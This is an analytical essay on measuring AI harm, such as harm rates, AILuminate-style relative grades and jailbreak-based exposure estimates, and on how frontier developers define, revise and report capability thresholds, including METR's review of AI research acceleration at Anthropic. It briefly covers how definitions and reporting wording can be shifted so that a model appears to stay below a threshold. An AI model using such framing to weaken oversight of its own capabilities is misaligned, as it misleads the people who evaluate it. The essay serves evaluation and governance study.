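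Two later OpenAI publications measure other things. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test that OpenAI developed with more than 80 mental health experts, and a score on it can't show whether the 0.15% has risen or fallen. OpenAI's first report on teenagers gives their average daily use and says that less than 2% of them use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. That percentage depends heavily on whether it covers a day, a month or the whole time a teenager has had an account.

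The 2025 estimates may remain hard to update even if OpenAI repeats them. OpenAI warned at the time that its tools would evolve and that later measurements might not be directly comparable.

### From a test score to exposure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, Technical University of Munich and Cornell University, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 79% of them, the main or only metric was the proportion of responses that passed or failed. Only 38% based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguished levels of harm severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. One researcher did the initial coding and another checked it, and Yu and colleagues advise treating the exact counts as indicative.

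They propose a simple conversion from a test result to an estimate of exposure:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests on some subject, and 1% of real queries are such requests, about 0.1% of all queries would get a harmful answer. Yu and colleagues applied this calculation to Claude 3 Haiku, taking refusal rates from the benchmark AIR 2024 and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Their main table contains an error, which readers can correct using the appendix.

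| Category | Refusal rate, main table | Refusal rate, appendix | Prevalence | Exposure, main table | Exposure, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1.15% | 0.12% |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 80.6% | 5.93% | 0.12% | 1.15% |

With the printed numbers, exposure to violence and extremism should be 19.4% × 0.79%, or 0.15%, instead of 1.15%. The appendix shows that the main table swaps the refusal rates and results of its last two rows, violence and sexual content. Swapping the prevalences would also make the arithmetic work, but the appendix confirms that those are correct. Sexual content therefore has the highest estimated exposure, and violence has about a tenth as much. The general argument still holds because similar refusal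 rates conceal large differences in exposure, but anyone who used the main table to set priorities would have started with the wrong category.

Like some jailbreak tests, the conversion treats every response short of a refusal as harmful. AIR 2024 scores harmful compliance as 0, an ambiguous response as 0.5 and a refusal as 1. Its refusal rate counts only responses that score 1, so the conversion counts ambiguous responses as exposure to harm. The conversion also assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test prompts and that both sources define each category the same way. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and say they are not aiming for precise estimates.

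They also say that the conversion preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one category, where the conversion multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but combining categories can change the ranking. Across these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85.1% of requests and the small version of Llama 3 refused 82.9%. But weighted by prevalence, Opus has the higher total exposure, at 2.0% against 1.4%, because it answered more of the common sexual requests. The definition of a harm rate that covers several categories therefore needs to fix the weights.

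Another of their calculations goes beyond exposure to estimate events. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright-related prompts written with known jailbreak templates. Yu and colleagues imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries, and assume that 1% of queries are jailbreaks of this kind. About 0.006% of queries, or 219 answers a year, would then infringe copyright. They estimate from US court filings and takedown notices that 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit or payment, which would mean 0.44 cases a year. The 1% is a stand-in that covers jailbreaks on every subject, because nobody has a reliable figure for copyright alone.

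A definition that weights harm by severity has to specify whether it means the typical case or the average one. One estimate uses a typical award of $31,591 to reach an annual cost of around $10,000. That award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of the few enormous awards. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the ordinary average would be about 13 times higher, and so would the expected cost.

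The review also includes a trial benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. For suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave responses below the "Good" level 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimate that Sol's total burden of potential harm is about 14 times Sonnet 5's. They calculate this burden by multiplying the estimated number of conversations by the average severity-weighted shortfall in the responses.

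Most of the gap comes from popularity. ChatGPT has an estimated 59% of teenage users and Claude 3%, so ChatGPT would have about 20 times the burden if the responses were equally good. Since the reported ratio is only 14, Sol's average shortfall per conversation must be roughly 30% smaller than Claude's. A parent choosing between the two would want this per-conversation comparison, which favors Sol, even though the burden figure favors Claude. A health agency deciding which company to approach first has good reason to use the burden.

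The numbers are rough. A language model graded the responses, and its grades exactly matched expert judgement on 77% of a sample of 30. The number of conversations per month is an assumption. The results for Gemini don't follow from the stated formula, which should give fewer than 8,000 monthly interactions for a 10% share of users, but the table has 14,000. Yu and colleagues say that the burden doesn't estimate how many people came to harm.

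### Grading against other models

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, runs the AILuminate family of safety benchmarks. The main safety test has 24,000 prompts per language in 12 hazard categories, and MLCommons keeps half of them private for official testing. Each prompt gets one response, and a group of specially trained models checks whether it violates a written standard. The system gets a grade based on how it compares with a reference system.

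| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many as the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses |

MLCommons combines the results of two models to make the reference, choosing the two that do best on the benchmark among open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Every grade except Excellent therefore depends on how those two models perform. Suppose the reference gives violating responses to 2% of prompts and another system does so for 1.2%. The other system has 0.6 times as many violations as the reference and gets a Good. If MLCommons later adopts better reference models that give violating responses only 0.5% of the time, the same system has 2.4 times as many violations as the reference and drops to Fair, even though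 its behaviour, the prompts and the grading standard haven't changed.

This design lets a buyer who doesn't know whether 1.2% is good see at once how a product compares with free alternatives. It may also cancel some effects of difficult prompts, since the reference is tested on them too. But it doesn't cancel the graders' false alarms. Suppose the reference's true violation rate is 0.5% and another system's is 2%, so the second system should be graded Poor. If the graders also flag 1% of acceptable responses, the measured rates would be about 1.5% and 3%, and the second system would be graded Fair. No system could reach Excellent with those graders.

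A grade therefore needs the names and versions of the two reference models beside it, because a rule such as "the two best small open models" will select different models as new ones appear. Vidgen and colleagues described software that tracks version numbers for tests and tested systems, which would make this easy to record. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed the safety test as version 1.0 and a related jailbreak test as a draft, version 0.5. By then the safety test also had official results in French, so "AILuminate 1.0" alone doesn't identify which prompts a system received. In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons also tells buyers not to rely on the benchmark alone.

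### Views and incidents

Social media companies faced the choice of denominator before AI developers did. In its reports on harmful content, Meta defines prevalence as the estimated share of content views that were of material that broke its rules. A post with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as a post with one. The share of posts that break the rules would be a poor substitute, because a platform could lower it by removing thousands of posts nobody read while leaving up a few that many people did.

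In a private chat, usually only one person sees each response, so the rate per response is close to a rate per view. But the same sentence may do more harm in the third hour of a conversation with someone in distress than in an answer to a single question from a novelist. No obvious equivalent of a view captures this difference. A chatbot developer that wants to copy Meta's method would probably have to publish rates both per conversation and per user, with a severity threshold for each.

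In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm can be an injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a test account has therefore created at most a hazard.

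This definition is clearer about which cases belong in the numerator than about how to find them. A database of incidents contains only the cases that somebody noticed, connected to an AI system and reported. If newspapers cover chatbots more next year, the count can rise while harm falls. Dividing by the number of users doesn't fix this. The seven suicides in the Journal's report are a minimum count of cases with a known link. A very large group of users will also include people who would have died by suicide without using a chatbot. Estimating how many deaths ChatGPT caused or prevented would require comparing its users with similar people who didn't use it.

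Unlike the other two quantities, incident counts can reveal a kind of harm that no test author thought to include and no classifier was built to detect, but they are a poor way to track trends.

### When people change their minds about harm

All three quantities depend on a judgement of what is harmful, and that judgement can change. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. If the earlier tests looked only for self-harm, a conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged a lonely user to spend less time with friends could have passed them and failed the later ones. An overall failure rate could rise after such an addition even if the model had improved on every subject.

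Suppose a developer reviews 10,000 conversations each year and finds 50 harmful ones in the first year. It then broadens its definition of harm and finds 60 in the second year, so the published rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6%. Applying each definition to both samples gives a different year-to-year change.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| New definition | 0.8% | 0.6% |

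The harm rate fell by 0.2 percentage points under either definition. If privacy rules prevent the developer from keeping the first-year conversations it needs for this comparison, it can instead rescore the responses from a fixed set of test conversations, although those may not represent its users.

The choice of judges can also change a rate, even when the wording of the definition stays the same. Yu and colleagues describe a study in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and ratings of emotional awareness differed by the raters' political views and race. If women on a panel call 6% of responses harmful and men call 4% harmful, an equal panel averages 5% and a panel that is four-fifths women averages 5.6%. A majority vote on each response would give another figure, because a response that 40% of judges consider harmful would count as harmless, even if those judges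 are the people it concerns most.

Adding more judges makes the average more precise but doesn't determine whose judgement should count. A developer can choose clinicians, a sample of the public or the people most exposed to a particular harm, and there are good arguments for each. Replacing one group with another changes the definition of harm, even if every judge reads the same instructions.

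## When has a model crossed a capability threshold?

A developer that has promised stronger safeguards for models that reach a capability threshold must decide whether a model has reached it, whereas a harm rate can rise by a tenth of a point without anyone having to act. The decision depends on the ability the policy describes, the tests the developer treats as evidence of that ability, and the rule for deciding which results are enough. Any one of these can change while the other two stay the same.

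### The ability, the tests and the decision

A capability threshold describes something a model could do in the real world, for example, helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. Developers can't test this by letting people try, so they use proxies, such as questions about laboratory protocols or exercises in which novices plan an experiment with and without the model. They then have to judge how far success on the proxy implies the real ability.

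The decision rule sets the result at which the developer acts. Suppose the developer's experts think that any model with the described ability would score at least 80% on 200 protocol questions. The standard error is about 3 points, so a model whose true score is 80% could easily get 77%. To keep the chance of missing such a model to 5%, the developer has to act at 80 − 1.645 × 3, or about 75%. If scores rise by five points between rounds of tests, it may prefer to act at 70% to give itself time to prepare. Raising the trigger from 75% to 80% would clear a model that scored 77%, even though the policy, the questions and the model had not changed.

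Google DeepMind builds a margin of this kind into its Frontier Safety Framework. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets alert thresholds below them on its tests. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the first cybersecurity level but not the level itself.

Capability tests are usually better at ruling an ability out than at confirming it. A model that fails simple protocol questions probably can't coach a novice through the work, but one that answers them all may still be little help in the lab. Once models pass a test, it can no longer rule the ability out, and the developer has to rely more on judgement. This has happened with tests of AI research ability. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic expressed lower confidence in its verdict on automated research because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that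 they no longer registered improvement, according to Benzinga (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Do equal-sounding levels mean the same?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all define capability levels for models that could help with biological and chemical weapons. The table paraphrases OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google's September 2025 framework and Anthropic's 2026 thresholds.

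| Level | Whom the model helps | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known threats, with meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Making a known weapon |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale, in reference scenarios |
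| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can run the whole process itself | A highly dangerous novel threat, or unaided production of a regulated or novel one |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Teams without the rare experts they would need | Making a novel weapon |

High and CB-1 are the most similar pair, but OpenAI fixes its comparison at the tools of 2021. If a free model already teaches novices as much as a new one does, the new model still gives meaningful help by the 2021 standard, but it adds nothing to what novices could download today. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with assessing both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given what everyone else has released. A threshold definition has to specify which risk it measures, because the marginal risk from an unchanged model falls whenever a competitor releases a comparable one.

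Google's level is based on how much harm a model adds, rather than on how much it helps someone make a weapon, as the other two are. Suppose a model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 1.5%. Few people would say it enables a novice to make a weapon. But if there were 100 attempts, and each success killed 10,000 people, the model would add 100 × 0.005 × 10,000 = 5,000 expected deaths, which Google might well call severe.

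The upper levels also differ. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that helps an expert develop a novel threat, while CB-2 depends on whether the model can replace the expert. A model that speeds up an expert's work but can't guide a team that lacks one could therefore reach Critical but not CB-2.

The thresholds differ more for AI research. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of research. Google's depends on whether the use of AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates. A company whose research had doubled in speed could meet Anthropic's threshold, and arguably Google's, but fall far short of OpenAI's.

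### The same names under new wording

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel biological threat. The 2025 version reserves High for models that help novices create known ones. In 2023 OpenAI rated models with their safeguards in place and allowed release only at Medium or below. High now describes what the model can do, and OpenAI may release such a model once it has added enough protection. Releasing a High model would therefore have breached OpenAI's policy in 2024, but it was normal practice by 2026.

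The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such an adjustment would change the requirements for a model that reaches High without changing the definition of High, so a reader who tracked only the definitions would miss it.

In 2024, Google set separate biology capability levels for helping amateurs and helping experts. In February 2025, it replaced them with a single level for helping low-resourced actors cause mass-casualty events, and that September it redefined the level in terms of expected harm.

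Anthropic numbers the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which makes the changes easier to follow. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, included a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. A model would meet it if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew in one year by as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year on average, so two years of growth was 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. In March 2025, Anthropic separated this threshold from a lower one, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

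Version 3.0 (February 2026) reorganised the policy around regular Risk Reports and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. METR (2026) reviewed the first of those reports and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, because the staff survey had too few respondents and too coarse a set of answers, and because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. By August Anthropic had updated the threshold again, and thezvi describes the new definitions as more specific than the simpler statements they replaced. The added detail reduces definitional uncertainty, but it also changes what is being tested, so a "not crossed" from 2024 does not mean the same thing as one from late 2026.

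### Crossed, treated as crossed, not ruled out

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run code, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and called the decision a precaution. It made the same choice in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. That August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and in September it rated Astra Critical.

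"Crossed" and "cannot be ruled out" describe the evidence, while "treated as crossed" describes how the developer responds to it. Suppose a developer calls a threshold crossed when it puts the chance that a model has the capability at 95% or more, and ruled out when it puts the chance below 5%. Models at 6% and 94% would both be labeled "cannot be ruled out", and the developer could apply stronger safeguards to both, to neither, or only to the second. Readers can't tell the two models' results apart unless the developer also reports a rough probability.

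In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that the model required them. A customer may see no difference between this and a definite finding, because the safeguards are the same, but the difference matters to anyone charting capability over time. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability, and Astra's Critical rating came about seven months later. OpenAI's models may have taken less than seven months to go from High to Critical, because GPT-5.3-Codex may not have reached High.

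### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that was attributable to AI. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on an investigation with access to the company's internal data and staff. In the central conclusions, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi also quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the investigation as her colleagues' work. From the report and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as if the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already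 been crossed.

The card and the report could both be right, because they need not be about the same quantity.

**Attribution.** METR's figure of 2 compares Anthropic with its own past. The threshold concerns the part that AI is responsible for, which METR guessed to be about 80% of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The extra speed is 2 − 1 = 1, so

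AI-attributable factor = 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

The pace of research with AI can also be compared with what the pace would be without it. Benzinga reported that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. On METR's figures, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so the pace with AI is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7 times as fast. Neither this calculation nor the first gives a doubling. The overall acceleration would have to be 2.25 for the first to reach 2, and about 2.7 for the second.

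Both calculations assume that other changes sped Anthropic up. METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, partly because research has diminishing returns. If the pace would have fallen to 0.9 times the old one without AI, AI's factor would be 2 / 0.9, or about 2.2, and AI would account for more than all of the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. METR was confident only that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

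Anthropic's 2024 wording used early 2018 to early 2024 as the baseline for measuring progress, and METR's baseline starts about where that one ends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics, driven by reasoning models, which first appeared in late 2024. If an index rose by 10 points a year before 2024, 15 a year during METR's baseline and 30 a year now, the current pace is double METR's baseline and triple the older one. METR's baseline could also make an ordinary recovery look like acceleration, since METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

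Part of METR's evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got a ratio of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, and that mathematics accounts for more of the change in the top scores on Epoch's index.

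A ratio of growth rates is also meaningful only on an interval scale, where every point represents the same amount of progress. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130. The yearly gain doubled, from 10 points to 20. On another index that ranks the models the same way, they might score 100, 110 and 121, and the gain would rise only from 10 points to 11. METR ran into this problem when it changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate then ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it leaves out this variation.

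**Unreleased models.** Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of about 1.7. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these included Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. An outsider applying the same definition to released models would get the lower figure. The date assigned to each model also matters. One date METR used was the day most Anthropic employees could start working with the model.

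The table applies METR's 80% to each estimate of the overall acceleration.

| Estimate | Overall factor | Old pace plus AI's contribution | Pace with AI ÷ pace without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's judgement for October 2026 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Lower figure that would not surprise METR | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Higher figure that would not surprise METR | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| AECI with newer unreleased models | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
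| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 | 1.1 to 2.1 |

Strictly, the 80% applies only to METR's judgement for October. The AECI figure covers the whole period since October 2025, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role early in that period. If AI's share over the full year was 50%, then AI contributed a factor of 1.45 to an overall factor of 1.9.

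A definition that requires a "sustained" doubling in the pace of progress should state how many months or successive models are enough. Otherwise a developer can keep waiting for one more model before concluding that the threshold has been crossed. A single jump can look like a faster pace. If models normally gain 10 points a year and a new training method adds another 10 once, that year contains two years of progress, and the next is ordinary again. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for one step up at Mythos and no change in the trend. The newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible, but some of that evidence was too recent for the Opus 5.5 card, since Anthropic finished training Model 4 in September or October.

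#### Productivity is something else

Several larger numbers in this debate don't directly show whether a model has crossed the threshold. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were exact, it would measure how fast researchers work, not how fast the company improves its models. If half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster and the other half to waiting for training runs, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of the time it used to, which is a speedup of 1.85.

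Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would make AI assistance as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI, including meetings and thinking, and calls this very unlikely.

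#### Just below two

METR also compared the public version of the August Risk Report with a private one. According to Brinsa, the public version put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

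Both phrases are true of 1.97, but readers would have learned from the first that the threshold was within reach, while the second sounds like a pass. The plausible values run from 1.3 to 3, so the 0.03 between the estimate and the threshold is uninformative, yet a decision rule without a margin bases the decision on that difference.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because models should cross an early warning threshold before the risk becomes high.

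That purpose also suggests how to settle the case. If the threshold requires a sustained doubling attributable to AI, METR's central figures put Anthropic slightly short of it, and nobody can honestly report it as crossed. If it requires only that two years of earlier progress now fit into one, Cotra's reading is the natural one. On either wording, the estimate is close and uncertain enough that Anthropic should treat an early warning threshold as reached. It would then apply the safeguards while the evidence is still incomplete, as OpenAI chose to do with ChatGPT agent.

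### Who may move the line

Developers write their own thresholds, so the people who are allowed to change a threshold work for the company whose model is approaching it. Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic lists changes to governance and review among the revisions in its August 2026 report, so a historical record has to include who had the authority to change thresholds at the time.

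A developer can have a good reason to revise a threshold as models approach it, because gaps in the wording matter little until a real case has to be decided. But this is also when a developer gains most from a favourable definition. In August Anthropic announced an updated threshold for AI research in the same document in which it judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of that research. An outsider can't tell from the new wording alone whether the update affected the judgement.

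A dated copy of both wordings would show what had changed. It would also help to list the unreleased models whose results the approvers had already seen. The most informative addition would be to take the last models judged under the old wording, judge them again under the new one, and record both verdicts. If Mythos 5 and Model 2 fell short of both thresholds, the revision made no difference to that decision. If they crossed the old threshold but not the new one, readers would know that the revision had put the company's own models back below the threshold, and could ask why.

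Anthropic can keep the underlying data confidential and still publish those verdicts, with an outside evaluator to confirm them. METR's investigation gave the public an outside conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can't repeat the calculation with a different baseline or a different share attributed to AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stands against its policy. That report could resolve much of the dispute without releasing the redacted evidence if it named the baseline period, the index, the models, the method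 of attribution and the length of time that counts as sustained.

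## How do other fields revise a measure without losing the series?

When metrologists, health statisticians and examiners change a definition, they measure some of the same things under both versions and use the overlap to connect the old figures to the new ones. AI evaluators could do the same by judging the same models under the old and new wording of a threshold. How much overlap they need depends on the scale. One object weighed in both pounds and kilograms is enough to convert every other weight. Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius takes two matched temperatures, because both the zero and the size of a degree differ. If a measure only ranks things, the conversion could be any rising curve, so a few matched cases reveal little about the cases between them.

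### The metre and the kilogram

In 1791, French scientists defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. A platinum-iridium bar later became the standard, and in 1960 a fixed number of wavelengths of krypton light replaced the bar. Since 1983, a metre has been the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Physicists chose that number to keep the new metre consistent with the old one. Using the previous definition, they had measured the speed of light as 299,792,458 metres per second, give or take about one, and they declared that value exact. Rounding it to 300,000,000 would have shortened the metre by 0.07%.

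The kilogram changed in the same way in 2019. Until then it was the mass of the international prototype, a metal cylinder kept by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The new definition fixes the Planck constant at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021) describes how metrologists connected the two definitions. They first calibrated the masses used in the Planck experiments against the prototype. A committee then reviewed every value of the constant published by July 2017 and recommended one. Because that value came from masses calibrated against the prototype, the prototype still had a mass of 1 kg just after the change.

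The 2019 redefinition of the kilogram moved uncertainty from the Planck constant to the prototype, the metal cylinder that had defined the unit. Before the change, the prototype was exactly 1 kg and the Planck constant was uncertain by about one part in 100 million. Afterwards, the constant was exact and the prototype had that uncertainty, which is 10 micrograms (µg). Every mass traced to the prototype kept its value but gained the same relative uncertainty.

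Under the new definition, the experiments that turn the Planck constant into an actual kilogram disagree by more than their stated uncertainties, so national laboratories use an agreed average called the consensus value. BIPM's *Dissemination of the kilogram from the second Consensus Value* (2023) and *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) give successive values.

| In force from | Mass of the old prototype |
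|---|---|
| May 2019 | 1 kg |
| February 2021 | 1 kg − 2 µg |
| March 2023 | 1 kg − 7 µg |
| March 2026 | 1 kg − 12 µg |

The 2026 value would have been 1 kg − 15 µg, the average of the last three international comparisons, but the rules allow the task group to limit any change to 5 µg, and it did so to keep the scale stable. The remaining 3 µg is small beside the standard uncertainty of 20 µg. However, the smoothing hid the direction of the recent results. The prototype measured 18.8, 15.2 and then 10.7 µg below 1 kg, so the results were getting closer to 1 kg while the consensus value moved further from it. Someone who saw only the table of consensus values might conclude that the prototype was steadily losing mass.

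The definition of the kilogram stayed the same throughout, and only the agreed way of realising it changed. This is similar to a laboratory keeping its written rules for refusals but updating its grading program. BIPM recommends that every calibration certificate name the consensus value it used, so later readers can tell which correction to apply.

### The volt of 1990

Electrical metrologists couldn't make their change invisible. From the early 1970s, they based their volts on the Josephson effect, in which a junction between two superconductors produces a series of exact voltage steps when microwaves strike it:

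voltage = step number × microwave frequency / K

Laboratories could reproduce these steps far more precisely than they could measure the Josephson constant, K, in ordinary volts. So they set K by convention, but different laboratories chose different values. Taylor's *New measurements standards for 1990* reports four standards in use, all significantly different from the official volt.

In 1988 the International Committee for Weights and Measures recommended that everyone use exactly 483,597.9 gigahertz per volt for the Josephson constant from 1 January 1990, "and not before". It labelled this value K with the subscript J-90, and metrologists wrote V₉₀ for the resulting volt. The subscript marked the value as a convention, which might differ from the true constant by about 4 parts in 10 million. *Guidelines for Implementing the New Representations of the Volt and Ohm* (Belecki, Dziuba and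 colleagues, 1989) called the result a "representation of the volt" rather than a unit.

The American volt became 9.264 parts per million larger on January 1, 1990, so a source that had measured exactly 10 volts in December measured 9.999907 volts in January, although the source itself had not changed. Belecki and colleagues expected that laboratories would have to adjust thousands of instruments. They told laboratories to annotate their control charts and leave the data from before 1990 uncorrected, which preserved the original record. Owners of voltage equipment with an uncertainty above 100 parts per million could ignore the change.

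The 2019 revision replaced the 1990 constant and moved the volt again, by about 0.1 parts per million. Under BIPM's *CCEM Guidelines for Implementation of the ‘Revised SI’* (2017), a measurement needs no correction until its next calibration if its 95% margin of error is at least 2.5 times the size of the change. At that limit, the chance that the old interval contains the correct value falls from 95% to 87%.

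AI evaluators could borrow this rule. Suppose a grader update raises refusal rates by 2 percentage points. A rate based on 200 requests has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is more than 2.5 times the 2-point shift, so the laboratory could leave the rate unconverted. A rate based on 20,000 requests has a margin of 0.6 points and would need converting. But the rule is safe only for single figures. The update shifts every model's rate in the same direction, so an average over many models could still show a false trend.

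### Causes of death

The World Health Organization revises its International Classification of Diseases (ICD) as medicine changes. The United States used the ninth edition to classify deaths from 1979 to 1998 and the tenth from 1999. The tenth had about 8,000 categories instead of 5,000 and new rules for choosing the underlying cause when a certificate listed several conditions.

Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect by taking 1996 death certificates that already had a code under the ninth edition and coding them again under the tenth. For each cause they calculated

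comparability ratio = deaths under ICD-10 / deaths under ICD-9

Septicemia accounted for 17,791 deaths under the old edition and 21,258 under the new one, a ratio of 1.1949. Deaths attributed to viral hepatitis fell from 1,346 to 1,123, a ratio of 0.8343. The ratio for heart disease was close to 1, at 0.9858, but this still meant 8,841 fewer deaths, more than twice the number that septicemia gained. A ratio of exactly 1 doesn't show that a cause was unaffected, because the deaths moving in may have balanced the deaths moving out.

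Anderson and colleagues also kept a change in grouping from affecting the ratios. The published tables were switching from a list of 72 causes to one of 113, and the old list combined accidents with the adverse effects of medical treatment. They sorted the old codes into the new list before comparing, so that the ratio for accidents would not mix the effects of the new classification with those of the new grouping.

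The conversion itself is a simple splice:

adjusted old figure = old figure × (new measure / old measure, in the overlap)

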